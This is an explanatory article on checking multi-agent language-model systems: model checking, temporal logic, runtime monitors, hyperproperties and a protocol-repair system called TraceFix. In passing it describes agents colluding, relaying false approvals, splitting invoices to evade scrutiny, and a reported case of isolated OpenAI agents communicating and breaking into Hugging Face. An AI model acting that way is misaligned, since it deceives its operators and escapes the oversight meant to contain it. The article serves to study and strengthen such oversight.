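# Verification and runtime monitoring of multi-agent AI systems before deployment at scale

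## Systems of many AI agents and the ways to check them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or a shared environment. Anthropic and Google both offer such systems to programmers, and AI laboratories run far larger ones internally. Checking them involves a problem that computer scientists have studied for about half a century: how to keep many programs running at once from interfering with one another. Most of the vocabulary below comes from that work. The new difficulty is that the agents use language models, whose behaviour nobody can determine by reading their code.

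An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as calling tools, over many steps. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of observation, reasoning and action, to which developers commonly add role instructions, tools and memory. For example, an agent that handles invoices reads an email, identifies a bill in it, calls an accounting tool, reads the reply and decides what to do next. All of this accumulates in the agent's context, the text the model is working from at any moment. Contexts are usually private. In the teams that *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies, agents share neither chat history nor internal reasoning, so an agent can pass on what it learns only through a message or a file in a shared directory.

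### Three ways of joining agents

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its bills. A requesting agent reads invoices and asks for payment. An approving agent compares each request with the company's contracts and approves or refuses it. A paying agent can move money. The company's one rule is that approval must come before payment.

The company could put all three under an orchestrator, a lead agent that assigns work. The orchestrator would pass the request to the approver, wait for the answer and only then instruct the payer. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agent behaviour, lists this design among the most widely used in practice. The design makes the system easier to check because the orchestrator's messages amount to a running summary of the whole task. It also concentrates risk in the orchestrator. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent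 Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, point out that every worker's result ends up in the orchestrator's context, which a large group can overload, and that losing the orchestrator can bring down the system.

Agents can also exchange messages as peers, so that the approver writes directly to the payer. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of its coding agent, describes a mixed design in which a lead creates the tasks but teammates message each other by name, each through its own mailbox file. With peer messages, the requester could tell the payer that the approver has agreed even if it has not. In the automatic permission mode of Anthropic's product, a classifier therefore treats an approval that one agent relays to another as untrusted input, not as the user's consent.

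Finally, agents can affect each other without any intended contact when they share resources such as files, a database or a bank balance, because what one does changes what another finds. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. The agents had no orchestrator or messaging and were linked only by a code repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a common folder, and any agent that tried to claim the same task later had to pick another. This worked well while there were many separate tasks. When the agents turned to compiling the Linux kernel, a single giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

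Some designers intend agents to communicate through a shared resource. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a product in which named agents coordinate on a message board while a verifier checks their work. But a shared resource can also connect agents whose operators meant to keep them apart. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with each other and broke into the company Hugging Face. In *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026), CBS News found the agents' ability to share knowledge worrying.

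A group's coordination protocol is the set of rules for who may send what to whom, who decides, and who may use a shared resource. Collusion is coordination among agents that their operators did not intend and would not approve.

### Making the rule precise

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "No payment before approval" is not quite precise enough, because it leaves out what must be approved, who must approve it, and what happens if the approver changes its mind. A program could check this version: "The paying agent pays an invoice only if the approving agent has already approved that same invoice and has not since withdrawn the approval."

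A lot can hang on such details. In Anthropic's agent teams, a teammate in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before it starts coding. The software grants this approval as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan. Such a team obeys "no coding before approval" every single time, though the approval is no evidence that anyone has looked at the plan. (The teammate's edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission prompts.)

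A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system. Under the company's rule that approval must come before payment, the trace "request, approve, pay" is allowed, but "request, pay, approve" breaks the rule at the second event, and no later event can undo the violation. The rule is a safety property, meaning a requirement that something bad never happens, and a finite trace can show that a system broke it. The term is narrower than "safety" in "AI safety", and the bad event may be as harmless as a duplicate email.

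A payer that never paid anyone would satisfy the rule, so the company also wants every request to end eventually in a payment or a refusal. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can show that a system violated it, because a request that is still waiting may be answered at the next event. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) makes the same point about run-time monitoring. The usual solution is to add a deadline. Requiring an answer within 24 hours turns the requirement into a safety property, because 24 hours without an answer violates it permanently. Real teams of agents do get stuck in this way. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

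Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic, goes back to a 1977 proposal by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→): G for "always", F for "eventually", and W for "until, or else forever". For a single invoice, the company's requirements are:

- (¬pay) W approve: no payment happens until there is an approval, and if none ever comes, no payment ever happens.
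- G(withdraw → ((¬pay) W approve)): after any withdrawal, no payment happens until there is a fresh approval.
- G(request → F(pay ∨ refuse)): every request eventually leads to a payment or a refusal.

The first two formulas together are the safety property, and the last is the liveness property. Any such formula φ defines a set of permitted traces, written L(φ) in *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013). Checking a system means determining whether its traces belong to that set.

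### Why checking each agent alone is not enough

At 10:00 the approver approves invoice 17 and tells the payer. At 10:05 it discovers that the bank details on the invoice are false and immediately withdraws the approval, but the withdrawal message is delayed in a queue. At 10:06 the payer, which has received only the approval, pays the invoice, and the withdrawal arrives at 10:07.

Neither agent did anything wrong. The approver acted on what it knew and corrected itself without delay. The payer followed its instructions to pay any invoice for which it held an approval and no withdrawal. Testing either agent alone, however long, would reveal no fault. But the trace of the group is "approve, withdraw, pay", which breaks the specification. The fault is in the coordination protocol, which lets the payer act on an old copy of the approver's decision. There is also a general proof that safe parts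 can form an unsafe whole.

*Token Coherence* (2026) puts an upper bound on the number of reasoning steps that an agent may take with an outdated copy of a shared file. A similar bound here would shorten the interval in which an agent could pay on an outdated approval, but not remove it. To remove it, engineers must make the check and the payment one indivisible step. The payment tool locks the approval record, reads it, pays, and then releases the lock. Anthropic's task list similarly uses a file lock so that two teammates cannot claim the same task at once.

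Failures between agents are common. *Token Coherence* cites Cemri and colleagues' analysis of 1,642 traces, which attributed 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents, meaning that they worked at cross purposes. Language models also introduce a kind of failure that older distributed programs did not have. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), messages can drift in meaning over several rounds even when no single step looks like an error. For example, the approver might write "fine, if the goods have arrived", and an orchestrator might pass this on as "approved", delivering the message on time but without its condition.

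### Proof, testing and monitoring

Before a system runs, engineers can use proof to show that every possible run of a model of its design meets a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system's possible states and the moves between them. The most automatic form of proof is model checking, in which a program searches every reachable state of the model for a violation. For the payment system, the model would include messages in transit, and the program would try every order in which they could arrive. It would find the late withdrawal and print "approve, withdraw, pay" as a counterexample, a run that violates the specification. A person or a program can also write a logical argument that the model meets the specification, and such an argument sometimes covers any number of agents.

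Proofs about these systems are limited by the formal model they rely on, because nobody has an exact mathematical description of how a language model will respond to an email. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* treats each agent as an opaque endpoint that can only react to messages, and a cautious verifier would assume that the endpoint may send anything the protocol permits. A proof under that assumption can establish that no money moves without a valid approval on record, provided that the real payment tool works as the model assumes, but not that the approver was right to approve. The number of combinations to check also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has ten possible states, three agents have up to 1,000 combinations and twenty agents have up to 10²⁰, not counting the messages.

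Testing covers a sample of the real system's runs. It requires a working system, a set of tasks, a realistic environment (here a fake bank and a stack of invoices, some of them fraudulent) and a way to grade each run. Developers test before release and should repeat the tests after every significant change. Because the tests use the actual language models and tools, they can expose mistakes that are missing from any abstract model of the system. A good overall score is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the group completes correctly and without violating the specification. A group that never pays anyone commits no violations, but it fails the tasks in which it should have paid.

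Tests cover only some of what a system can do. If 1,000 independent test runs show no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a company with 100,000 invoices a month, that means up to about 300 bad payments, assuming the tests resemble the real work. The late withdrawal depends on a coincidence within a minute or two, so a tester would probably never see it without delaying messages on purpose. Carlini had a similar difficulty with the compiler that his agents wrote. To locate bugs, he compiled some files of the Linux kernel with it and the rest with a trusted compiler, but he still had to search for pairs of files that failed together but worked independently.

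A runtime monitor is a program that reads events from the current run as they happen and reports whether the system has broken a specification. It needs the specification and a stream of events but not a model of the agents. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) considers the method particularly useful for black-box systems. A monitor for the payment rule only has to keep one of three states for each invoice: "not approved", "approved", or "violated". An approval moves the invoice to "approved", a withdrawal of approval returns it to "not approved", and a payment while the state is "not approved" moves it to "violated".

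A monitor checks only the one trace it is given and, unlike a tester, does not make up situations to try. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, describes this as a trade-off between very precise information about that trace and limited coverage. The report notes that engineers also use monitors before deployment, for testing and debugging, so the same monitor can check the test runs and later the live system.

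If the monitor only reports, the company learns of a bad payment after the money has gone. Enforcement means blocking, changing or stopping an action because a monitor has flagged it, so the monitor has to sit between the payer and the bank. It also has to receive the relevant events. A monitor that read only the payer's mailbox would miss the withdrawal, just as the payer did. Some misbehaviour can't be detected from the order of events. Chain-of-thought monitoring, the automatic reading of a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, might catch a requester that is planning to split a large invoice into small ones to avoid scrutiny. This method depends on interpreting text, so it can raise false alarms and miss real misbehaviour.

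### What "deployment at scale" means

Deployment at scale means growth in four respects: more agents, longer runs, more permissions and more owners. Each of them makes the checks harder.

The number of ways agents can interact grows quickly as agents are added. Three agents form 3 pairs, while the 128 agents in the largest groups that Qi and colleagues tested form 8,128. Crashes also become more likely. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of crashing during a task, a group of 100 will lose at least one agent 63% of the time. Anthropic advises its customers to start with three to five agents, but researchers already run much larger groups. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports how the company's agents settled a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. The group that found the answer had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once,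 and the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on this problem took 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need about ten months, without sleep, to read them all. OpenAI had the finished proof checked in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, and says that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. The Lean check verifies the proof but provides no evidence about how the agents behaved while producing it.

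Longer runs give errors more time to build up and pass from one agent to the next. Carlini's project ran for two weeks over nearly 2,000 sessions, and each session began with no memory beyond what earlier ones had left in files. Permissions determine how much damage an error can do, and one agent's permissions can pass to the rest of its group by default. In Anthropic's agent teams, if the lead runs with permission checks switched off, so do all its teammates. Carlini ran his agents with the checks off, but inside containers that separated them from his own machine.

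The agents in a system may belong to different organisations. If the agent that approves payments belongs to a company and the agent that makes them belongs to its bank, each organisation has its own logs, clock and definition of an approval. Neither holds the complete trace, and neither can install a monitor on the other's machines without permission.

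## Mathematical limits on verifying and monitoring groups of agents

Checking groups of agents is hard partly for practical reasons, such as the millions of messages that a large group exchanges, and partly for mathematical ones. Computer scientists have proved that some questions about groups take an enormous amount of computation, and that no program can answer certain others in every case. They have also proved that, for some rules, a monitor cannot determine whether a group complies, however long it watches. Faster computers do little to overcome these limits, but engineers can often get around them by asking a slightly different question.

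### How a model checker searches

A model checker works on states and transitions. A state is a complete description of the system at one instant, and a transition is a move from one state to another. Take a single invoice in the payment system, and suppose that it receives at most one approval, one withdrawal and one payment. A state could then record five things:

- what the approver has decided (nothing yet, approved, or withdrawn)
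- where the approval message is (unsent, in transit, or delivered)
- where the withdrawal message is (the same three options)
- whether the payer has paid
- the state of the monitor for the payment rule ("not approved", "approved", or "violated")

The transitions are the approver's two decisions, the delivery of either message, and the payment. The payer may pay once it has received an approval and no withdrawal. Including the monitor turns a rule about the order of events into the simpler question of whether the system can ever reach a state marked "violated".

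Only 12 of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162 combinations are reachable. The others cannot occur, for example because a message would have to arrive before the approver sends it. The program starts from the initial state and lists every state one move away, then every new state two moves away, and so on. At the fourth move it finds a violation and prints the path that led there: approve, deliver the approval, withdraw, pay. This is the late withdrawal again, and no counterexample is shorter because the program searches in order of distance.

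If the payment tool checks and pays in one indivisible step, the same search visits all ten reachable states and finds no violation, which proves that none can occur, though only in this model.

A model checker can also refute a liveness property, which no finite trace can do. In a model with finitely many states, an infinite run must revisit a state. A path into a loop with no payment or refusal is therefore a counterexample to "every request is eventually answered". For example, the approver might ask for a missing document, receive the same incomplete file and ask again, forever. Some loops are unrealistic, such as one in which the network holds a message forever while everything else carries on. Engineers exclude these with fairness assumptions, such as that every message eventually arrives, and the proof then depends on them.

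Unlike a model checker, a monitor usually cannot tell whether a system has returned to an earlier state. As Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, a monitor usually observes only some of the system's variables, so two identical observations may come from different states. But a monitor's task is much easier, because it only has to determine whether one trace belongs to L(φ), the set of traces that the specification permits, while a model checker has to determine whether all of the model's traces do.

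### How the number of states grows

A computer can easily check twelve states, but the number multiplies with each new agent. If each agent has 20 states, five agents have 20⁵ = 3.2 million joint states and ten agents have 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. A program that checks a million states a second would take about three seconds for five agents, about four months for ten, and six and a half years for eleven. The number of transitions also grows with each agent. If each of ten agents can choose among three moves at every step, each joint state has up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint moves.

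Twenty states is also very low. An agent that tracks thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and the possible contents of a language model's context are far too numerous to enumerate. Whoever models the agent for verification has to replace that context with a few categories, such as "has seen an approval".

General-purpose model checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV (mentioned in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) have long had ways to reduce the work. One is symbolic model checking, which computes with formulas that describe many states at once instead of listing each state. For example, the formula "withdrawn and unpaid" stands for every state that fits it. This works as long as the formulas stay short, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

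Abstraction merges states that differ only in details irrelevant to the rule. For example, the simplified model could replace the amount of an invoice with "above the limit" or "below the limit". A finding that the simplified model obeys the rule carries over to the real system only if the model permits everything the real system can do. For a language-model agent, this means assuming that it may take any action its tools allow. The model checker may therefore raise false alarms by reporting counterexamples that the real agent would never produce.

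If agents are interchangeable, a model checker can ignore which agent is in which state and count how many are in each. For ten identical agents with 20 states each, this symmetry reduction cuts the 10¹³ joint states to about 20 million. The reduction assumes that swapping two agents changes nothing, so it fails when agents have different roles or permissions, such as requester, approver and payer.

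Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the joint model. Engineers write a contract for each agent, stating what it may assume about the others and what it guarantees. They check each agent against its contract and then check that the guarantees justify the assumptions. The method depends on the quality of the contracts. It must also guard against circular arguments, since "A behaves if B does" and "B behaves if A does" are both true even when both agents misbehave.

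Parameterised verification aims to prove that a property holds for any number of agents. For example, a file lock can keep two agents from claiming the same task. An agent can create the lock file only if the file does not already exist, so no agent's action can take the system from at most one lock holder to two, whether there are three agents or 10,000. In other cases, a mathematician may be able to prove that any violation in a large group would also appear in a small one, which a model checker can then search. These arguments assume that all the agents follow the same rules and communicate in restricted ways. No algorithm can find such a proof, or a counterexample, for every family of systems.

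### What a coalition can force

Ordinary temporal logic describes what happens in all runs, or in at least one. For groups of agents, engineers may also want to know what some members could bring about against the resistance of the rest. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, treat this as a game. At each step every agent chooses a move, and the combination of moves determines the next state. A strategy is a rule that picks an agent's move on the basis of what has happened so far. Their logic, ATL, adds an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a coalition, meaning any set of agents. For example:

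⟨⟨requester, payer⟩⟩ F violated

This formula means that the requester and the payer have strategies that together guarantee that the payment rule is eventually broken, whatever everyone else does. The company wants the formula to be false.

Alur and colleagues use a railway crossing with a train and a gate controller to show how alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) differs from ordinary temporal logic. An ordinary formula can state that in some run a train without permission stays outside the gate, but that might be true only because the train chooses to wait. An ATL formula can state that the controller can keep the train out no matter what the train does.

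A program evaluates the payment formula by working backwards from the set of states marked "violated". It adds every state in which the coalition has a joint move that leads into the set whatever the other agents do, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The formula is true in exactly the states in the final set. Alur and colleagues proved that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to m × ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the game and ℓ is the length of the formula. The problem is PTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

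Model checking with alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) takes time polynomial in the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of agents. ATL therefore adds little to the computation that model checking requires, but it does not remove the growth in states.

ATL allows only one temporal operator after each coalition. The richer logic ATL* allows any combination, so it can express that the approver can ensure that either the requests eventually stop or approvals keep coming forever. Alur and colleagues showed that checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that any algorithm's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2⁵ is about 4 billion, and 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 18 billion billion. If the length of the formula has a fixed limit, though, the time is again polynomial in the size of the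 game. Specifications that people can read tend to be short, so I don't expect this bound to be the main obstacle in practice.

### When agents cannot see each other's reasoning

Real agents, unlike those in these games, do not see the whole state. Logics of knowledge describe what such agents can know. An agent "knows" a fact if the fact holds in every state that looks the same to that agent. When the payer pays the invoice at 10:06, it cannot tell a state in which the approval still stands from one in which a withdrawal is in transit. It therefore does not know that the approval stands, even in runs where the approval does stand. Engineers could require the payer to pay only when it knows that the approval stands, and the locked approval record meets that requirement. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* adds knowledge to ATL's coalition operators, so one formula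 can describe both what agents know and what they can force.

Private information makes questions about coalitions much harder. If agents see only part of the state (imperfect information) but can base their moves on everything they have seen so far (perfect recall), checking ATL is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002, based on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea published the first full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

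They show how to turn any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 try to keep the system in states marked "ok" forever. Agent 3's choices determine which cell of the machine's memory tape a run represents. Agent 1 cannot distinguish certain pairs of neighbouring runs, so it has to make the same moves in both, and agent 2 has the same problem with other pairs. These constraints link all the cells. The two agents can stay in "ok" states only if their moves reproduce the machine's computation exactly, and they can do so forever only if the machine never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every machine, whether it halts, so no program can determine, for every game, whether agents 1 and 2 can succeed. Neither this proof nor the bounds for ATL and ATL* depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture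 that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026.

Teams of language-model agents look a lot like this. Each agent has a private context, so its information is imperfect, and it acts on the whole transcript in that context, which is close to perfect recall. The difficulty arises with just two agents. Alur and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable for a coalition of one, although it can take exponential time.

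The resemblance is incomplete because real agents have limited contexts and real runs end. Either limit makes the problem decidable in principle, since only finitely many strategies remain, but their number may be very large. An agent that receives one of four possible observations at each of five steps can have 1,364 different histories. If it has two possible actions after each history, it has 2¹³⁶⁴ strategies, a number with 411 digits. An agent without memory, which reacts only to its latest observation, has 16 strategies.

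*Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem is also decidable for agents with perfect recall if their observations form a hierarchy, so that each agent sees everything the agent below it sees. An orchestrator that reads all of one worker's messages fits this pattern, but two workers with separate private contexts do not, because neither sees everything the other sees.

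Safety can be checked more simply, with the polynomial algorithm, by assuming that the agents see the whole state. A coalition with full information can do anything that it could do with less, so if the requester and the payer cannot force a bad payment with full information, they cannot force one with private contexts either. The check may raise false alarms about attacks that would need information the agents lack. It does not work for abilities that the company wants its agents to have, because the approver and the payer might be able to settle every valid invoice with full information but not with private contexts.

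### Safe agents that form an unsafe group

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The smallest example has two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden goal f, and a rule that whoever has both capabilities can reach f. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂, so neither can reach f alone, but the pair can. For instance, suppose one agent can read the payroll file but can't send anything outside the company, and another can email outsiders but can't read the file. Together they can leak everyone's salary.

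The closure of a set of capabilities is everything obtainable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden goal. Spera proved that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. This can happen only if some rules need several capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, the union could reach only what at least one of the two sets could already reach alone.

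Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is old. Security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine permissions, and Alur and colleagues noted in 2002 that a system can violate a requirement even if no component could violate it alone. Spera adds a version for agents' capabilities and a practical check, which pools the capabilities of the whole group and computes their closure. The check takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, so it is fast for any particular group, provided that someone has written down all the rules.

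Spera also proposes computing in advance a list of all minimal unsafe combinations, meaning those that become safe if any one capability is removed. According to the paper, deciding whether a given combination belongs on this list is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable unless P = NP. This appears to be a mistake, because one can check quickly by computing the closure of the combination, then computing it again with each capability left out in turn. Computing the full list is still hard because it can be exponentially long.

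Spera, who works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found rules that need several capabilities in 42.6% of them. Many of these rules were identified automatically, and most were presumably harmless, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary. The figure suggests that combinations matter in ordinary tool use, but it does not measure how often they are dangerous.

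The theorem also allows for contracts that restrict how agents combine capabilities. Spera's model assumes that a group can use every capability its members have and that no agent ever loses one. Engineers can design a system where this assumption is false. For example, if the agent that reads the payroll file can write only to a folder that the emailing agent cannot open, the group cannot combine the two capabilities. Engineers can then check each agent separately against a contract that covers both what it does and what it passes on. So the theorem rules out inferring that a group is safe because each agent is safe alone, but it does not rule out a proof from contracts that together imply safety.

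### What a monitor can conclude

A monitor needs no model of the agents, so the growth in states hardly affects it, but it is limited because it observes only the beginning of a run. Bauer and colleagues therefore give monitors three possible verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the specification, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They also show how to turn a formula into the smallest deterministic monitor that reaches each verdict at the earliest possible event. For a well-known collection of specifications, almost all of these monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

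The company's three formulas behave quite differently under this scheme:

| Requirement | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|
| No payment before the first approval | "False" if a payment comes first, "true" once an approval comes first |
| No payment after a withdrawal without a fresh approval | "False" after a violation, otherwise "inconclusive" |
| Every request eventually leads to a payment or a refusal | Always "inconclusive" |

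After a year without a bad payment, the verdict on the withdrawal rule is still "inconclusive", because the next event could be a violation. The monitor is useless for the last requirement, because it can neither confirm that every future request will be answered nor show a violation.

A specification is monitorable after a given trace if some continuation would still lead to a verdict of "true" or "false". *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) describes non-monitorable properties as those for which no finite observation can be conclusive. Two more examples are "the agents eventually stop rewriting the shared plan" and "the orchestrator checks on every worker again and again, forever", and adding a deadline would help with these too.

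Monitors also work for some properties that are not safety properties. One example is the rule "if the first decision is an approval, the payer never exceeds the limit; if it is a refusal, an explanation eventually follows". This is not a safety property, since a missing explanation might always come later. It is still monitorable, because a monitor can detect a violation after an approval, and after a refusal it can confirm that the rule has been satisfied once an explanation appears.

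### Rules that compare several runs

A monitor cannot check some requirements even if it watches a run to its end. Suppose that two reviewing agents are supposed to judge an invoice independently, and both approve it. If the second copied the first without leaving a visible message, the trace may be the same as if each had examined the invoice properly. To tell which happened, one would have to compare the run with another in which the first reviewer refused and everything else stayed the same.

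Clarkson and Schneider named requirements of this kind in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each of which is itself a set of traces. In one of their examples, "the mean response time in each run is under one second" is an ordinary property, because each run passes or fails by itself. Requiring the mean over all runs to be under one second is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. Another example is noninterference, which formalizes "these agents do not influence each other" as the requirement that the actions of one group of users have no effect on what another group observes.

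Two runs are enough to refute some hyperproperties. For example, if the second reviewer must always give the same answer for the same invoice, two runs with different answers for one invoice violate that rule. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers may differ without any outside influence, and a tester has to compare how often each answer occurs. Suppose the second reviewer approves 50% of borderline invoices when the first refuses and 60% when the first approves. The tester needs about 400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

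Other hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite number of runs. One version of noninterference requires that for any two runs, there be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other. Failing to observe the third run does not prove a violation, because that run may still occur.

Standard temporal logics refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues) extended linear temporal logic with phrases such as "for every run" and "there is a run" to create HyperLTL. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) presented monitors for HyperLTL that read several runs in parallel or one after another. For a fixed number of parallel runs, deciding whether a formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst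 case. Monitoring can also use a lot of memory, because a new run may have to be compared with many earlier ones. Finkbeiner and colleagues report that their optimisations reduce memory use significantly.

Engineers can prove an ordinary property of an agent by assuming that the agent may do anything its tools allow. The proof then also holds for the real agent, which does only some of those things. This method can fail for hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets the requirement that they not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit does only what the first system could do, but it leaks the secret every time. A proof that a freely behaving model of an agent keeps a secret may therefore not hold for the actual agent. The method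 still works for hyperproperties that a finite set of partial runs can refute.

In a live system, a monitor can observe only the run that happened, so it can't compare that run with one in which a single input was different. Engineers can replace the hyperproperty with a stricter rule about single runs, such as Clarkson and Schneider's example of a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file. A simple monitor can enforce this ban, which keeps the file's contents from leaking if the network is the only way out. But the ban also blocks every harmless message an agent tries to send over the network after reading a file.

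## Proofs about the coordination protocols of language-model agents

Proofs about how agents coordinate usually assume that the language model may produce any output. They therefore concern the ordinary software around the model: which agents may send messages to which others, which agent holds each lock, which agent's turn it is, and which tools each agent may use.

"Any output" usually means any choice from a list. A designer might let a reviewing agent either approve or ask for changes. The model checker then tries both options at every point where the reviewer could act, even if the real agent almost always approves. The surrounding software has to convert anything else the agent writes into one of the listed options, or reject it.

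### Repairing a drafted protocol with counterexamples

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, present a system in which a language model drafts a coordination protocol and a model checker looks for its mistakes. It works in six stages:

1. A design agent reads a description of the task in plain English. It lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the channels, meaning who may send which kinds of message to whom.
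2. The design agent writes a short program for each agent in PlusCal, a language that resembles pseudocode. The programs contain only coordination steps, such as sending a message or taking a lock. Where an agent will have a decision to make, its program has an "either … or" with a branch for each option.
3. Software translates the programs into TLA+, a formal language for describing concurrent systems, and the model checker TLC searches the reachable states.
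4. If TLC finds a violation, a repair agent receives the counterexample and edits the programs. Stages 3 and 4 repeat until TLC finds nothing wrong.
5. The system copies each agent's verified program into that agent's prompt, together with a list of its permitted channels and locks.
6. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the list from stage 1 does not allow.

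TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock, that no agent finishes while still holding one, and that no messages remain unread once all agents have finished. It also looks for deadlocks, states in which some agents have not finished but none can act. To keep the search finite, the system normally allows at most three waiting messages per channel and counts a fourth as a violation. Xia and colleagues chose not to check liveness properties, because a reviewer who repeatedly rejects work may be right to do so.

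One draft, for a team of software developers, contained a classic deadlock. A developer agent had to lock the code repository and then, while still holding it, the build server. A testing agent had to lock the same two resources in the opposite order. TLC found that the group could get stuck like this:

1. The developer locks the repository.
2. The testing agent locks the build server.
3. The developer asks for the build server and waits.
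4. The testing agent asks for the repository and waits.

Each agent waits for the other to release its lock, so neither can continue. They don't deadlock if the developer takes both locks before the testing agent takes its first. The agents never deadlocked in nine test runs with the faulty draft, so testing could easily have missed the problem. The repair removed the steps in which each agent took the other's lock, so the developer now locks only the repository and the testing agent only the build server.

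Another standard solution is to make every agent take locks in the same order, such as alphabetically. In a deadlock over locks, the agents wait for each other in a circle, so at least one of them must hold a later lock while waiting for an earlier one, which the rule forbids. The design agent evidently used this rule, since all nine tasks that involved only locks passed TLC on the first attempt.

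The tasks with messages caused more trouble. In one, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor were to write a survey paper, and TLC found a deadlock that took 97 steps to reach. The analyst stopped work after supplying each researcher with figures once. The reviewer then asked one researcher for a revision, and the researcher requested new figures from the analyst, who had already stopped. The reviewer was waiting for that researcher, and the editor was waiting for the reviewer. In the repaired version, the analyst keeps working until every researcher has finished. After a similar repair to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

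Xia and colleagues tried the system on 48 tasks in 16 families, such as medical consultation, drug discovery and software pipelines, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the design agent. Thirty protocols (62.5%) passed TLC on the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 easy ones but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. The median check took less than a second and the longest took 57 seconds, so the growth in the number of states was manageable for these groups of at most seven agents.

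The perfect final score makes the results look slightly better than they are. Five repairs dealt with TLC running out of time by shortening the queues or simplifying how the model handled retries. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such a simplification can remove behaviour the task needed, in which case the proof covers a slightly different protocol from the intended one. They also designed the tasks themselves.

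### What happened when the agents ran

A verified protocol is useful only if it helps real agents. Xia and colleagues therefore ran all 48 tasks in simulated environments under four set-ups, with two small OpenAI models and up to two deliberately injected faults, for a total of 3,456 runs. These are the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini:

| Set-up | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
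|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in prompts, with monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in prompts, without monitoring of channels | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A central mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol or locks | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. With the weaker model, gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the set-ups with a monitor or a mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two.

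The chat room's poor result is weak evidence for verification, because its agents also had no locks. A separate, more informative experiment on 15 tasks kept the monitor and compared verified protocols with versions that had failed TLC's check. Verification reduced deadlocks and livelocks from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

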